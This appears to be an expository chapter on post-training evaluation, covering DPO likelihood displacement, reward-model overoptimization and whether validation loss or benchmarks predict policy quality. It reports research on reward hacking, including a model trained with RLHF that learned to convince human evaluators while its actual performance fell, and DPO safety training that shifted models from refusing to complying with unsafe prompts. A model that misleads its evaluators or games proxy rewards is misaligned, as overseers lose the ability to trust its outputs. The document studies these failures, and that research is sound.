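In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) first studied likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability, in a simple setting. They gave models a statement and asked for a one-word reply showing agreement or disagreement. They trained each model on the preferred words for one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training for four combinations of model and word pair, with each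 figure averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

In the first row, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it say "Yes". The change in the third row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer.

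The explanation is that each token has a vector, and a DPO step raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the two are similar in meaning, so the subtraction can remove most of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with "No" and may even point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a score they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). A model computes an internal vector, or hidden embedding, before it predicts each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, then

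$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition for displacement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested the score by sorting the UltraFeedback preference dataset by CHES and training models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability the higher the group's score, and in the lowest-scoring groups they became more likely.

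Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement in the same test. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer that was longer than the preferred one. The shop therefore can't find its risky pairs just by looking for drafts with similar wording.

The most serious result came from an attempt to make models safer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a collection. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

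As the DPO loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, the models were trained to prefer one refusal over another, yet much of the probability lost by refusals shifted to answers that complied. The training data contained nothing about being helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

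Removing the risky pairs and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though the gain was smaller than with filtering.

Displacement does not always do this much damage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, which suggests that the probability often moves to equally good answers. With refusals, the alternatives are much worse and easy to count. If the shop had trained its assistant to choose the more polite of two refusals to disclose a customer's address, it could count actual disclosures to see whether probability had moved from refusing to disclosing.

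Later work confirms that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updates from one preference pair also changed the probabilities of related responses to other prompts, which may add to displacement in larger datasets. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

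### Raising the preferred answer's probability

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, tried to correct displacement by changing the loss instead of the data. They multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-f\,u(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This weakens the push against the rejected answer. If the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, it also weakens the accidental push against the preferred one. In UltraFeedback's test set, 71.4% of pairs had gradients with a positive inner product, so most preferred answers should benefit.

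A smaller $f$ gives preferred answers more probability but lowers implicit reward accuracy, the metric shown in DPO logs. The drop is severe at $f = 0.5$ and very small near 1. To see the effect on generated answers, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations that GPT-4o graded out of ten.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
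|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f=0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |

The experiments covered 16 settings, including some that changed $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen, so the best scores are partly a result of trying many settings. A difference of 0.2 is also small when measured on only 80 conversations. The method is safe to try near $f=1$, but these results are not enough to show that it usually improves a model.

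Yang and colleagues also report that at $f=0.95$ the new method gave a perplexity of 4.5 on preferred answers, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss, so the typical probability per token was 22% under the new method and 5% under DPO. Although the new method made the preferred answers much more probable, its score on MT-Bench, which tests generated answers, was slightly lower than DPO's on Llama and the same on Qwen.

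The new method also beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge was given the dataset's reference answer and told to reward closeness to it as well as general quality, which favours a method designed to keep the model close to the preferred answers.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Experiments on reward models need many judgments of quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

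They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$. The gold score rose at first, more slowly than the proxy, then levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted it well, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d)$$

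The constants $a$ and $a'$ set the initial benefit, and $b$ and $b'$ set how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. For best-of-N, the formula puts the peak at $d=a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. A developer who sees only the reward log would see the same upward trend on both sides of the peak.

The three researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the predictions held. Because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of $N$, that sixtyfold increase raises $d$ only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of $d$, which is one reason to watch it more closely.

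Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$ and $b'$, so the gold score peaked later and higher before declining. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. If the shop has only a few thousand labelled pairs, its data is not far above that threshold. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. This gives some support to using validation loss to compare reward models within one family.

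A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with newer models. Its proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and its gold model has 70 billion. It proposes a different formula, with a square root and a logarithm, which fits well across model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods. The 2022 equations may therefore not describe newer models best, even where the general method of prediction still works.

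According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves further from its starting point. This happens even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

A small simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows one way the decline can arise. The policy picks points on a plane, and a small neural network learns to predict their true reward. The network ranks points accurately where the initial policy picks them. As training moves the policy elsewhere, this accuracy falls quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls. Retraining the network to be accurate near the current policy lets the true reward improve again, and three rounds bring the policy close to the best possible one. For a language model, this suggests measuring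 the reward model's accuracy again on the fine-tuned model's own answers, because the earlier measurement applies to the model as it was before training.

### Reward models with deliberate errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, while Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the labels in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

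For every combination they asked how much of the possible improvement a policy kept when it had only the proxy to learn from. If $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the initial policy, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ the policy optimized on the proxy and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ the one optimized on the gold model, the measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

A value of 1 means that training on the proxy worked as well as training on the true reward, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. The prompts came from RewardBench, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

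More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.66 and 0.47. Ignoring ties, this means the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO, compared with 50% for choosing at random. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

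Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in measuring accuracy on answers from the model to be trained. Doing so lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, perhaps because PPO pushes the policy into the range where most answers are good.

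The subject of the prompts also mattered, but accuracy on one subject did not always predict results on that subject well. Accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on the same prompts under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. PPO updates one set of weights on all the prompts together, so training on one subject can affect another. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved predictions slightly, raising the correlation under PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.

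These correlations probably overstate how good a proxy accuracy is. All ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in random label errors. Errors in real preference data often follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers, and a policy can exploit a pattern much more easily than random noise.

### When the most accurate reward model is not the best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and a dataset of questions that need long factual answers. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by training the reward models for anywhere from 2 to more than 5,000 steps, which gave accuracies of 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance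 and 44% to 70% for completeness. Reward models in the middle of the accuracy range produced the best policies for all three qualities and at all three model sizes.

The result has several weaknesses. The largest T5 model in the experiment has under a billion parameters, and all the reward models share one architecture. The less accurate reward models were also trained for less time, so we can't tell whether accuracy or training time made the difference. The policies were judged by three other reward models, not by people. Those judges had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, about the same as the most accurate reward models in the experiment. They are wrong in roughly 22% to 30% of comparisons, so a policy may have won because of their errors.

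Still, judges that resemble the most accurate reward models should, if anything, favour policies trained on those models. They did not, which suggests a difficulty in training. For relevance, the most effective reward model gave higher and more varied scores, as the theory of reward variance predicts, but for factuality the most effective one gave less varied scores, so variance can't fully explain the results.

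Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why training on an inaccurate reward model can work better than training on an accurate one. Policy gradient pushes up an answer in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average. Suppose the shop's assistant writes a bland stock reply half the time and an excellent reply 1% of the time. The stock reply is worth 0.6, the excellent one 1, and the average over all replies is 0.4. The push on the stock reply is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, and the push on the excellent one is $0.01\times0.6=0.006$. Training on the true reward would at first mainly produce more stock replies.

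If a reward model wrongly gives a mediocre stock reply a score of zero, training makes that reply less likely and leaves more probability for an excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay training for arbitrarily long, so some errors of this kind speed up learning. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect when training is limited. The proofs assume a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

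They then designed versions of accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to cause harm. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The results don't justify seeking a less accurate reward model. Whether an error helps depends on which answers it affects and on the policy being trained, and accuracy alone doesn't show where the errors are.

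### Newer reward models

Many recent reward models are language models that write out a comparison of two answers before giving a verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, took two such models with nearly identical accuracy and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
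| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving in tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The developer would have had no warning of this from the reward curve or the benchmark scores.

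Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind the reward models' judgments. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but bases that preference on the reply's bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists without becoming more sympathetic. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause.

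A second experiment comes closer. It compared two kinds of reward model, built from the same Qwen3 models and the same data. One kind was trained to give correct verdicts, and the other to give correct verdicts for sound reasons. The second kind produced better policies. At 14 billion parameters, though, it was also more accurate on RewardBench 2 (92.0% against 88.1%), so better accuracy may account for part of the gain. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether a reward model's reasons matched them.

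*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before answering with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models did better on stored pairs but usually trained worse policies. Accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model would train a policy. Reward models from partway through training sometimes beat the finished ones, which partly supports the accuracy paradox on newer models. Size was a more reliable predictor, and making the reward model larger improved the policy even when the reward model was already the bigger of the two. A learned gold model again supplied the final scores.

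Reward-model size also mattered in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a family of reasoning models. A 72-billion-parameter reward model gave better results on a chat benchmark than a 7-billion-parameter one, even after adjusting for style. With the smaller one, scores tended to rise because answers got longer. Benchmark accuracy followed reward-model quality overall, but a higher score did not guarantee a better policy.

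How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance can depend on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. Both analyses used the same reward models and policies, so only the choice of benchmark can explain the difference. Malik and colleagues add that the match between reward model and policy also matters, since reward models that scored high on their benchmark often failed to help a policy built from a different base model.

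### Cause, and the limits of a gold reward

When two policies share a starting model, prompts and settings and differ only in their reward model, any difference in their outputs comes from the reward model or from chance variation between runs. This is harder to establish from a survey of finished models, because laboratories with better reward models may also do everything else better. The refusal experiment supports a similar conclusion about data, since removing particular pairs removed the harm. These experiments show that a proxy can improve while training on it makes the outputs worse. We can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary projects, because the researchers chose the conditions, sometimes to provoke the failure.

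People also may not agree with a gold reward model. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, the result depended on which of ten reward models served as the gold model. The gold score hardly fell, however hard they optimized against the proxies, when the gold model had been trained on unaltered labels, but it declined under nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been reversed. The distance at which a gold score peaks is therefore a poor estimate of when customers would start to notice a decline.

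Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they share a base model or training data. If both overrate long answers, a policy that becomes more verbose will score higher on both, and the experiment will not detect the damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that their set-up also omits labelling errors, such as a labeller choosing an answer that only appears to do what was asked.

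This last problem can also occur with human judges. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on RLHF with a reward model trained on human preferences. Human evaluators rated the model's performance 9.4 points higher after training, while a measure of its actual performance fell by 1.8. The model had become better at convincing its evaluators. For the shop, a higher approval rating from staff who read the replies would not show whether the refunds were correct.

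## Studies across many models and checkpoints: when proxies predict results

Researchers test how well a proxy ranks ordinary models by measuring both the proxy and the outcome on many models and checking how closely the two agree. In several of these studies, the proxy and the outcome agree closely enough that a developer could do much less testing.

### Choosing a reward model for best-of-N

The strongest result in favour of proxies concerns reward models that pick the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had one model, the openly available Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They then had 113 reward models score those answers, and worked out what the test results would have been if the system had always returned each reward model's favourite. The average result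 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. (Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

Every reward model chose from the same answers, so better results can only have come from better choices. Questions shared between the benchmark and the tests don't explain the correlation, because about 70% of the benchmark's prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Scores on the factual accuracy part had the highest correlation overall, perhaps because spotting false statements helps with many kinds of task.

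If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.87 means that the reward model with the higher benchmark score also chooses better answers in about 84% of random pairs. That figure applies to pairs from the whole range of 113, which includes some very weak reward models. A developer normally chooses from a shortlist of good ones. If $k$ is the spread of benchmark scores in the shortlist divided by the spread in the full set, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation within the shortlist is

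$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

For a shortlist with a quarter of the full spread, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.40, and the benchmark ranks only about 63% of pairs correctly. The benchmark would still help the shop avoid a bad reward model, but the shop shouldn't rely much on a gap of one or two points between good ones.

### Choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing version trained on the same preference data as the reward models, averaged 60.3. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced the worst policies. But among reward models suited to this policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result, close to that of the DPO version. The benchmark could therefore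 identify weak reward models but not predict which of the adequate ones would produce the best policy. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences in how easy the reward models were to use.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly when used in PPO. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu family. Although both descend from the same Llama base model, the policy's results dropped significantly. Results also dropped, though by less, when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a smaller KL penalty and found the same gap.

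They advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the finished model. The shop would then train a reward model from the same starting point as its assistant, on messages like those its customers send. A benchmark score isn't enough to choose a reward model, partly because of reward variance, which depends on how differently the reward model scores the answers that this particular policy writes.

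The score on a popular benchmark can also become a worse measure of quality as developers tune their models to it, which is a Goodhart effect. Leading models on the first RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on the second, partly because the second is harder. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for reward models published by others than for those they had trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark, in which case its scores partly reflect that tuning.

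Average results on public tests are still a proxy for what people want. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2025) checked reward-model metrics against human preferences. They measured 12 metrics in 12 domains, using a large dataset of human preferences and another of answers whose correctness a program can verify. They then ran RLHF end to end and had the public vote on the resulting models on a large crowd-sourcing platform. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses the results to predict how good a policy a reward model will produce. A full training run for every reward model would be prohibitively expensive, so they aimed to run the experiment once and let other developers use the cheaper metrics.

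This is a better basis than agreement with another reward model, but a benchmark built this way can still miss a failure. The two reward models that Lai and colleagues compared scored almost the same on its human-preference data, but training with one of them produced a much worse policy.

### Validation loss within one recipe

Someone fine-tuning a single model only needs to choose among several runs on the same data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested whether validation loss can guide that choice. All three work for Baseten, which sells model services. Their data came from four customer tasks, which they label security, leasing, support and docs.

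The researchers scored 224 fine-tuned checkpoints of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples. The runs differed in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and in batch size, the number of examples behind each update. Some runs updated all the model's weights (full fine-tuning). Others used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

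For each task, every checkpoint wrote the final reply in the same 200 held-out conversations. GPT-5.5 graded these replies using an evaluation that Baseten had built with the customer. O'Neill and colleagues also computed each checkpoint's loss on the reference replies to the same conversations.

Within one model, dataset and training method, checkpoints with lower loss usually produced replies that received higher grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade was therefore negative, ranging from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

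The expected relation appeared in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. In the other two, both with full fine-tuning of Qwen, the rank correlation was slightly positive, at 0.13. Each of these two combinations had only eight runs, and their losses were so similar that they were not much use for choosing among the runs. Grades based on 200 replies are also noisy. At an 80% pass rate, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so small real differences between runs would be hard to see.

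The way Baseten made the training data probably strengthened the relation. For each example, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised the draft until it passed. O'Neill and colleagues then graded the checkpoints by the criterion the training answers had already met, so a model that imitates those answers more closely should get better grades almost automatically. They acknowledge that the judge is not independent of the training objective.

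The shop's past conversations have not been treated this way. Suppose a third of its human agents quote an outdated refund deadline. A candidate can lower its validation loss by learning to predict the old deadline a third of the time, and it will then give customers the wrong deadline about that often. Before relying on loss, the shop would need to check that the held-back replies are ones it wants the assistant to send.

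The correlations also leave out the worst failures. Four checkpoints, all trained at the highest learning rate in this comparison, wrote answers that did not end. O'Neill and colleagues excluded them because too many of their replies could not be graded. They also excluded any run that did not beat the original model's loss. The result therefore applies to checkpoints that had learned something and could finish their answers, and a developer has to generate some text to identify them.

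Even within one model and dataset, a slightly lower loss may not mean better replies when the developer changes something else. O'Neill and colleagues compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with another called Muon. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. On all four datasets, Muon's loss was equal to AdamW's or lower by at most 0.012. The average grades differed by 0.015, too little to detect with 200 replies, so a developer who chose Muon for its lower loss would have no evidence of better replies.

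### Correlations within groups and across them

O'Neill and colleagues also compared nine models that had not been fine-tuned on these tasks, six from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family. Within each family, models with lower loss got better grades on every dataset. Across all nine models, the correlation between loss and grade was only −0.35. On some of the tasks, Llama models predicted the reference replies better than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse replies of their own.

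A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop fine-tunes two base models, A and B, three times each.

| Run | Base model | Validation loss | Replies that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | A | 1.1 | 70% |
| 3 | A | 1.2 | 67% |
| 4 | B | 1.2 | 77% |
| 5 | B | 1.3 | 74% |
| 6 | B | 1.4 | 71% |

Within each base model, the pass rate rises by 3 percentage points each time the loss falls by 0.1, so the correlation is −1. Across all six runs, the correlation is exactly zero, because model B has higher losses but writes better replies, which cancels the relation within each model. If the shop chose the run with the lowest loss, it would pick run 1 and miss run 4, whose pass rate is 4 points higher. Runs 3 and 4 have the same loss, but their pass rates differ by 10 points.

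The shop could recover the relation within groups by subtracting each base model's average loss and average pass rate before combining the runs. The correlation would then be −1 again. O'Neill and colleagues did something similar with their fine-tuned checkpoints, putting losses and grades on a common scale within each model and dataset. Their correlations of −0.38 to −0.88 therefore don't apply to a choice between Qwen and Llama. The evidence against using loss for that choice comes from the nine untuned models, only three of which are Llama models. Repeating the comparison with fine-tuned models would be worthwhile.

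Another reason to avoid comparing losses between families is that loss is an average per token, and different families divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same reply a total log-probability of −60. If one model's tokenizer splits the reply into 40 tokens and the other's into 50, their losses are 1.5 and 1.2, although the reply is equally probable under both.

Raw losses also can't be compared across datasets, such as Baseten's support and leasing data. The average number of reply tokens per example differed by a factor of about 20 across Baseten's four datasets. In the wider set of LoRA runs, the choice of dataset accounted for 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size each accounted for 7% or less.

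Combining groups can also create a correlation that is useless within any of them. O'Neill and colleagues tested a second proxy, sharpness, which measures how much the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Less sharp models are sometimes better at new tasks. Across the nine untuned models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.90 with grades, compared with −0.35 for loss. But larger models had both lower sharpness and better grades, and adjusting for size reduced the correlation to about −0.15.

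Among the fine-tuned checkpoints, where size was fixed, sharpness predicted grades less well than loss did in every group, and in one group its relation to grades had the opposite sign. When O'Neill and colleagues compared only pairs of checkpoints with almost equal loss, the flatter one had the better grade in 57% to 77% of cases. Flatness may therefore help a little in predicting grades, but far less than one would expect from the −0.90.

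The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2. Its 113 reward models varied in family and size, and larger ones tended to score higher. The result supports using the benchmark to choose from a mixed list of reward models, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark would rank ten training runs of the same reward model. Wen and colleagues came closer to that situation by comparing ten reward models that shared a base, and they found lower correlations, especially for PPO.

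### A lower loss with worse mathematics

Even when the model, data and training method stay the same, the run with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for two epochs on a large collection of mathematics problems, once at each of seven learning rates. They measured validation loss on 10,000 held-out examples. With AdamW, higher learning rates lowered this loss but also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

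Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between fixed and generated text. When a model generates its own text, an early mistake can lead it into contexts that the reference solutions rarely contain. The model can handle those contexts badly with little effect on its validation loss. They prove, for a simple control problem, that one policy can have much lower validation loss than another and still perform much worse when its own decisions determine the situations it faces.

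The proposed remedy, DoPr, changes the optimizer. A model's internal signals vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and ordinary training concentrates on the directions with the most variation. DoPr rescales each update so that the model learns from all directions more evenly. With DoPr, lower loss generally went with higher accuracy, and average GSM8K accuracy across the seven learning rates was 3.9 percentage points higher than with AdamW. In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, DoPr improved the best GSM8K score at most learning rates, though its final training loss was no better than AdamW's and sometimes worse.

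The comparison of validation loss and accuracy covers only seven learning rates on one model, and it comes from a paper that proposes a solution to the problem. Still, its result conflicts with what O'Neill and colleagues found when they varied the learning rate for the same Llama model. The choice of test is one likely reason. Baseten's held-out conversations came from the same source as the training data, and the judge applied the criterion that those data already met, whereas GSM8K is a separate benchmark with its own questions and format. The two studies also used very different amounts of training data, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

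### When the task score is the misleading proxy

Accuracy on a real task can be the wrong measure to judge a model by if the model has another stage of training ahead, even though it seems safer than any loss because it depends on the model's own answers. Many reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. Separate teams often handle the two stages, and the first team usually passes on the model with the highest score.

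Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the model that scores best after supervised fine-tuning is still best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. Each reinforcement-learning run took up to five days, and they did at least four runs for every version of the supervised stage. They measured final performance by accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama-3-8B models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

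Heavy repetition of the training data was one reason for the mismatch. On the MATH-500 benchmark, models trained on more varied data without repetition scored 5% lower than models trained on repeated data after the supervised stage, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. Some repetition did help, since in most experiments two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

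Training on the shortest worked solutions raised scores quickly, because they resemble what the model would have written anyway. But the resulting models gained less from reinforcement learning and ended with lower scores than models trained on a random selection.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. The first was validation loss. As a model trained repeatedly on the same data, its accuracy kept rising, but its validation loss eventually rose too, a sign that it was memorising the examples. Models with higher validation loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

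The other predictor was pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Kang and colleagues used $n=256$ and $k=64$. A model that gets a question right in four of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% on that question but a pass@64 of 69%.

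To see why this helps, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%. Model B has a 30% chance of solving each question, so its pass@1 is 30% but its pass@64 is almost 100%. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in these experiments, has the model write 16 answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Model A's 16 answers to a question are either all right or all wrong, so none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. Model B gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to almost every question, so it has much more room to improve, even though its pass@1 starts 30 points lower.

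The table compares the predictors across models trained on data from the same source but with different numbers of examples and epochs. Kang and colleagues calculated $R^2$, the share of variation explained, by fitting a line to some of the models and testing its predictions on the rest.

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama-3-8B, rank correlation | Llama-3-8B, $R^2$ | Mistral-NeMo-12B, rank correlation | Mistral-NeMo-12B, $R^2$ |
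|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

These figures come from only 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and one of 0.90 has an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.0. The Mistral results alone could not establish that either new predictor is better, but the Llama results also favour the new predictors.

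When the models were trained on different selections of data, validation loss could not be used to compare them because each selection had its own held-out examples. Pass@64 still predicted the final score, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for ordinary accuracy. However, it requires many answers per question, which takes a lot of compute when the answers are long.

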